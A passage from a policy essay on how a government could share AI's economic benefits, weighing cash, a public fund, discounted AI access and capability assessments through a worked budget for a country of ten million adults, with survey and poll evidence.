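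**Published allocations** let people see what their school or clinic should have received. Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson found that Ugandan schools received only 13% of a government grant meant for them between 1991 and 1995. The government then began publishing the transfers in newspapers, and by 2001 schools were getting more than 80%. The economist Paul Hubbard later argued that other reforms deserve some of the credit. Publication works best when each school is owed a known sum. If the ministry announced that it had bought 1,000 chips, the farmer still wouldn't know what her clinic should have.

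**Independent sample surveys** can find people whom the program never reached. Surveyors could visit about 385 randomly chosen clinics to estimate the share with a working service to within about five percentage points. They could also ask nearby residents whether they can get the help they need, using the voluntary methods described earlier for capabilities.

Surveys alone don't fix anything, and the UN plan's idea of paying for results can hurt the people it is meant to help. If a ministry fails to reach rural clinics and the donor stops paying, the farmer loses again. Under a better rule, agreed in advance, the donor would send the next installment directly to residents or local clinics if the survey found that too few people had benefited. This would give the ministry a reason to reach residents and give them some protection if it failed.

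### Why should taxpayers pay?

A nurse in Ohio might ask why her taxes should buy computing power for another country when Maria can't afford a lawyer. If Americans alone provided the UN's $3 billion, each would pay about $9. The low cost makes the spending easier to accept but doesn't justify it.

The best moral argument for sharing with other countries is that AI can cause losses in a country more easily than that country can tax AI companies to compensate for them. If an American company's model replaces call-center workers in the Philippines, the Philippine government loses income tax and may be unable to tax much of the company's profit. The inheritance argument for a public royalty also applies to people abroad.

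Other arguments appeal to self-interest. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could use shared benefits to bring other countries into a coalition for safe AI development. Dennis and colleagues add that AI tools that stop cyberattacks or detect new diseases abroad can also protect people at home. Competition for influence is another motive. China's World AI Cooperation Organization launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to Mills's *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (2026).

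These arguments favor different recipients. A government seeking allies would give most to countries with ports, minerals or chip factories, while one trying to reduce poverty would give most to the poorest countries. If a government describes spending meant to win allies as poverty relief, taxpayers can't judge whether the spending is working. Separate budgets for the two goals, each with a published rule, would let them judge each one.

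Taxpayers could also object that AI will spread without their help. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models and that prices are falling quickly. This is a good reason not to subsidize chatbots that people can already use for free, but a weaker objection to paying for electricity, internet connections or safety tests in languages that companies neglect.

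### Why accept access that someone else can withdraw?

Companies already decide which countries may use their models. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria. A country that accepts free access could later lose it, for example after a trade dispute. Dennis and colleagues warn that losing promised benefits could leave a country more vulnerable than if it had never relied on them. For example, a hospital that had dismissed its records staff because AI did their work would need time to rehire them.

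In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) are skeptical for the broader reason that "sharing" can keep poorer countries dependent. They argue that these countries have rarely received a fair return for the biological samples they give to medical researchers. In 2007, Indonesia withheld bird flu samples because it expected that it couldn't afford the resulting vaccines. In 2011, the World Health Organization's members agreed on a system under which companies that use such samples commit to providing some vaccines, medicines or other help. Indonesia had influence because vaccine makers needed its samples. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India's huge market could give it similar influence over AI companies, but a small, poor country may have to bargain as part of a group.

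In *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues (2026) call on the G7 countries to establish enforceable guarantees of safe and durable access. An irrevocable guarantee would conflict with the Oxford framework's limits on dangerous uses, because a supplier has to be able to stop someone from using its model to plan an attack. A contract could list the grounds for suspension, require a year's notice except in an emergency, and let an independent panel hear appeals. It could also require the supplier to deposit money in advance to pay for a replacement.

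Buyers also need to be able to stop using a model. According to allAfrica, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told a UN summit in November 2026 that a country's ability to cut off a model "has to be a condition of the sale". That right is of little use if cutting off the model would also stop essential services.

Chips inside the country and open models that run on them are harder for a supplier to withdraw, though the chips will eventually need replacing. Access to a more powerful foreign model can still be worth accepting for work that could continue without it. A hospital could switch the model off for a day each year to check whether staff can still find patients' records, order drugs and read scans.

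## A worked choice for a country of ten million adults

Maria's government has $12 billion a year to share, or $100 a month for each of its ten million adults. It needs several more numbers to choose among cash, ownership, AI access and capabilities. The numbers below are invented, though some can be checked against real programs.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Adults whom a flat payment fails to reach | 2% |
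| Return on a public fund after inflation | 5% a year, of which it pays out 4% |
| Retail price of AI access | $20 a month |
| Government's bulk discount | 30% |
| What recipients think the access is worth | 60% of the retail price |
| Cost of assessing one person's abilities | $150 |

### The reason for sharing

The government should first say why it is sharing the money, because the reason affects who should get it. Compensation for jobs lost to AI would go to a minority of adults, and poverty relief would go mostly to the poorest. Suppose the government's reason is instead that AI draws on knowledge everyone inherited. That supports equal shares, so it counts against any good that reaches only some people or is worth far more to some than to others.

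### Cash

Cash does well on most of the earlier test questions, and its main weakness is that it doesn't reach everyone. If it misses 2% of adults, 200,000 people would leave $240 million a year unclaimed.

South Korea's experience suggests that 2% is realistic. In 2025 it offered spending coupons to its whole population. The Asia Business Daily's *33,000 Vulnerable Individuals Miss Out on Consumption Coupons* reports that 98.96% of eligible people applied, and 98.91% of those on basic welfare benefits. A second round left out the top 10% by income, and the application rate fell to 97.5%, according to the same newspaper's *97.5% Apply for Second Round of Consumer Coupons... 4.45 Trillion Won Distributed*. The income limit may have confused some people, but the drop may also have occurred because the second coupon was worth less to the poorest. At the overall rates for the two rounds, Maria's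 government would miss between 104,000 and 250,000 adults.

Some of them may not want the money. In The Asia Business Daily's *First Round of Consumption Coupons Reaches 98.9% Application Rate*, an official says that even after staff visited people at home, quite a few seemed to have decided not to apply. Maria's government should count refusals separately, so it knows how many people it still has to find. It would have the same problem with dividends or AI accounts, because it would use the same register of adults.

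### A public fund

The fund described earlier, which receives the whole $12 billion every year, would pay each adult $48 a year at first and pass the $1,200 yearly cash payment in its 23rd year. But its total payments wouldn't catch up with the total paid in cash until the 43rd year, when someone who was 30 at the start would be 72. The fund would by then hold about $64,000 per adult, which is valuable only if later governments leave it alone.

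The argument for investing some of the money is that wages may stop being most people's main source of income. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) models an economy in which nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of capital. In the model, giving everyone capital reduces inequality in both wealth and income. A basic income funded by a tax on capital reduces only income inequality, and one funded by a tax on AI use or tokens reduces neither. These are long-run results from a theoretical model, so they don't show how soon the government will need the fund. They are still a reason for the government to tax profits instead of tokens, whatever it hands out.

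The law should also set the payout before the fund buys its first share. Income from the US government's stock holdings goes back to the government with no predefined use (Fortune, 2026).

### AI access

An AI allowance is worth more than cash if

v ÷ (1 − d) > 1

where v is what recipients think the access is worth, as a share of its retail price, and d is the government's discount. With the assumed numbers, each dollar the government spends gives recipients 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 86 cents of value. Cash gives them a dollar, so it does better unless each dollar spent on access also brings other people at least 14 cents of benefit, for example by saving judges' time. If recipients valued access at 80% of its price, a dollar would buy $1.14 of value. The two are equal at 70%.

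| Discount | Valued at 25% of retail | Valued at 60% | Valued at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.25 | $0.60 | $0.80 |
| 30% | $0.36 | $0.86 | $1.14 |
| 40% | $0.42 | $1.00 | $1.33 |
| 92% | $3.13 | $7.50 | $10.00 |

The 60% figure is probably too high for most people. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) offered about 1,900 American AI users between $1 and $500 to give up all AI tools for a month. The median user would have accepted about $11.40, or 57% of the $20 subscription price. The average was $124.50 because some users value AI very highly, but a free subscription saves even them only $20. If each valuation is capped at $20, the study's demand curve implies an average of roughly $11, or 55% of the retail price.

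That average leaves out people who don't use AI, who were 44% of American adults in the figures that Brynjolfsson and colleagues use. If access is worth nothing to them, the average across all adults falls to about $6. The survey also asked about giving up every AI tool, including the free ones that people would keep without an allowance. By July, users' valuations had fallen slightly, according to Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*

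Recon Analytics, a consultancy, came closer to measuring what paid access adds by asking people who use ChatGPT for free what they would pay. Heavy users named an average of $11.80 a month and casual users $4.92. The 60% assumption therefore fits heavy users, but about 25% is closer for casual users.

The assumed discount may be wrong in the other direction. UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* gives a price of $144 a year per license, down 40% from $240, with limits on the more advanced features. At a 40% discount, someone who values access at 60% of retail gets a dollar of value per dollar spent. California State University's renewed contract costs $13 million a year for up to 675,000 users, according to LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*. That is about $1.60 a month per user, or 92% below the $20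 price, though the university version isn't the same product.

At $1.60 a month, access for all ten million adults would cost about $190 million a year, and even casual users would value it at more than it cost. Whether cash or access is the better choice therefore depends heavily on the price the government can negotiate.

The two universities pay different prices partly because UC Davis buys licenses only for staff who request them, while California State pays for everyone. *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026) reports that only about 47% of California State's students and staff had activated their accounts. Covering everyone at $1.60 per person is still cheaper than buying $12 licenses on request if more than about 13% of adults would request one.

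Even at a low price, Maria's government would hear objections from people who would rather spend the money on something else, as well as arguments from supporters. California State renewed its contract while facing $144 million in budget cuts, even though faculty had petitioned against it. Local News Matters (2026) quotes supporters who replied that some students would otherwise have to use limited free versions with weaker data protection.

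### Capabilities

Assessing every adult at $150 each would cost $1.5 billion, an eighth of the budget, before anyone got help. Assessing a voluntary sample of 50,000 would cost $7.5 million, or 75 cents per adult in the country. Split evenly among 100 districts, the sample would provide 500 results per district, enough to estimate to within about four percentage points the share of adults who can answer an official letter.

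### Where the ranking changes

Cash is the best choice under the assumed numbers if the aim is to give everyone an equal share. The fund suits a government that cares more about income in 20 or 30 years, and AI access at a 30% discount is a slightly worse way of spending the same money today. Assessing every adult individually is hard to justify, but a sample survey is cheap enough to add to any of the other goods.

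| If this changes | Then |
|---|---|
| Recipients value AI access at more than 70% of retail | Access beats cash at a 30% discount |
| The discount rises above 40% | Access beats cash even at a 60% valuation |
| The fund earns 7% a year | Its annual payment passes the cash payment in year 19 instead of year 23 |
| The fund earns 3% a year | Its annual payment passes the cash payment in year 29 |
| An assessment costs $5 instead of $150 | Assessing everyone costs $50 million, though people still have to show what they can't do |
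| The government wants to compensate people who lose their jobs | Unemployment insurance beats an equal share of anything |

### A mixed scheme

The government doesn't have to spend the whole budget on one good. It could divide each adult's $100 a month like this.

| Part | Per adult each month | Total each year | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $80 | $9.6 billion | An equal share that people can use now |
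| Public fund | $15 | $1.8 billion | Income in later years if wages fall |
| Services and checks | $5 | $600 million | Help that individuals can't easily buy, and finding people the scheme misses |

AI access doesn't need its own budget line. The government can negotiate the 30% discount and let anyone exchange $14 of their monthly cash for a subscription that retails at $20. People who think it is worth less than $14 will keep the money. If a company offers a price near California State's, the government can instead buy access for everyone and deduct the cost from the monthly payments.

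The country could also offer free AI courses, but it shouldn't require people to take one to receive their share. Singapore gives six months of premium AI tools to citizens who attend a course (Tan, 2026, *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses, new skills centre*), and Malta has a similar condition. That condition makes sense for a training program, but here it would deny an equal share to people who lack the time or confidence to attend.

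The fund would pay only $7.20 per adult in its first year and about $159 in its twentieth. If AI profits pushed the budget above $12 billion, the government could put half the increase into the fund, which would then grow faster without any cut in cash payments.

Of the $600 million for services and checks, $550 million would pay for advice centers, AI courses and clearer official letters. The survey would cost $7.5 million, and individual assessments for up to 200,000 people who asked for specialist help would cost $30 million. The remaining $12.5 million would pay for audits and for finding adults who hadn't claimed. Maria wouldn't need an assessment to get help with her eviction notice at an advice center.

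### What an official could say

A minister might explain the scheme in these words.

> AI learned from centuries of other people's work. Nobody alive has a better claim to that inheritance than anyone else, so every adult gets the same share. You'll get $80 a month in cash. You can use some of it to buy an AI subscription at the government's discount. We'll invest another $15 a month in a fund that pays everyone an equal dividend each year. We'll spend the last $5 on advice centers that anyone can use and on checking that the scheme works. You can get the money without telling us what you earn or who you live with. We'll publish the accounts every year.

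Suppose 200,000 adults have lost their jobs to AI. An opponent could reply that cutting everyone's cash from $80 to $60 a month would free $2.4 billion a year, enough to pay each of those workers $12,000. On this view, most people would barely notice the missing $20, and the workers might keep their homes.

The minister can answer that unemployment insurance already covers lost wages and that the $80 was never meant to. This works only if the insurance is adequate. If benefits run out after three months, the opponent is right, and the government should extend them before it pays a surgeon $80 a month. It could extend them to everyone who is out of work, so no one would have to prove that AI caused their job loss.

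### Would people accept it?

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* is the best survey for testing the minister's reasons. It questioned 1,041 people in 64 countries about why AI's benefits should be shared: 46% chose AI's basis in shared human knowledge, 32% chose compensation for lost jobs, and 13% chose payment for the use of personal data. The minister's opening would therefore suit many audiences, though in Europe compensation for lost jobs came narrowly first. The respondents all had internet access and two-thirds were under 35, so they don't represent any country's voters.

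In the same survey, support for cash depended on the question. Asked what their community should get if AI automated many jobs, 57% of people chose free public services and only 10% chose cash. But 67% wanted a global AI fund to send cash straight to people. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them. Respondents' most common worry about an AI wealth fund was corruption, so the minister has good reason to promise published accounts. Few people wanted AI tools for their communities. Even in sub-Saharan Africa, where support was highest, only 19% favored them.

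Equal shares are harder to defend. If money was short, 55% preferred to give more to fewer people in genuine need, which is close to what the opponent said.

In the United States, polls suggest that people like sharing AI wealth but want help with work at least as much. In Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*, 65% said everyone should get a direct financial benefit. Most groups' first choice was cash funded by a tax on AI profits, while the youngest adults leaned toward ownership and retraining. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 39.9% picked an AI dividend from a list of policies, 37.3% picked free retraining and 36.3% picked easier access to unemployment benefits, figures too close to rank reliably.

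On other poll questions, people put work ahead of cash. Data for Progress found that 74% of voters would support an AI tax to fund job training, 74% would support one to create jobs, and 59% would support one to fund a basic income. Workers in a poll described by Fortune (2026) supported wage insurance, free training at community colleges and advance notice of layoffs. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that people in a survey of 12,000 Americans about a future with almost no paid work preferred a jobs guarantee to a basic income. The most common view in the same survey was that every citizen should own an equal share of AI systems and robots, so people can want both ownership and work.

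Public ownership is popular when pollsters ask about it directly. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* reports 69% support for moving half of AI companies' stock into a public fund. Support was 64% when the question named Bernie Sanders as a backer, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026).

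CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) used a tougher test, measuring support for 79 economic policies after giving respondents short arguments for and against each. Supporters still outnumbered opponents for 61 of them. Policies on jobs and training did significantly better than those on income support, taxes or ownership.

The minister's explanation would probably persuade many people that they deserve a share, but it would be more convincing if she announced better unemployment insurance and training at the same time. None of these surveys asked people to choose among cash, a fund and AI access when all three cost the government the same amount. Before passing the law, the government could put that choice to a random sample of 1,000 adults, after showing them the minister's explanation and the opponent's reply.

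### Warning signs after a year

The government should publish its warning signs before the first payment so that it can't change them to excuse a bad result. The thresholds here are starting points that it could adjust in later years.

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| More than 2% of adults haven't claimed, or the poorest districts lag the average by more than a percentage point | Visit people who haven't claimed, record refusals separately, and pay the others what they missed |
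| More than a fifth of the people whose payments the agency stopped win them back | Investigate before stopping payments |
| The fund pays less than the published formula requires | Make the treasury repay the difference |
| Three companies make up more than half of the fund | Sell some of their shares and buy a wider range |
| Fewer than half of the people who exchanged cash for AI used it in the past month | Offer to switch unused subscriptions back to cash |
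| The AI provider scores worse on independent tests or tightens its limits | Demand a refund, and change provider if the service doesn't improve |
| In districts with new advice centers, no more people can answer an official letter than before | Find out whether people know about the centers, then change the service or the letters |

The government needs a contract it can leave if the AI service gets worse. California State can cancel its agreement each year if it gives notice, and Maria's government should insist on the same right.

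If the survey results are poor, the government should keep the cash unchanged, change how it spends the $550 million for services, and ask tenants who tried to get help what went wrong.
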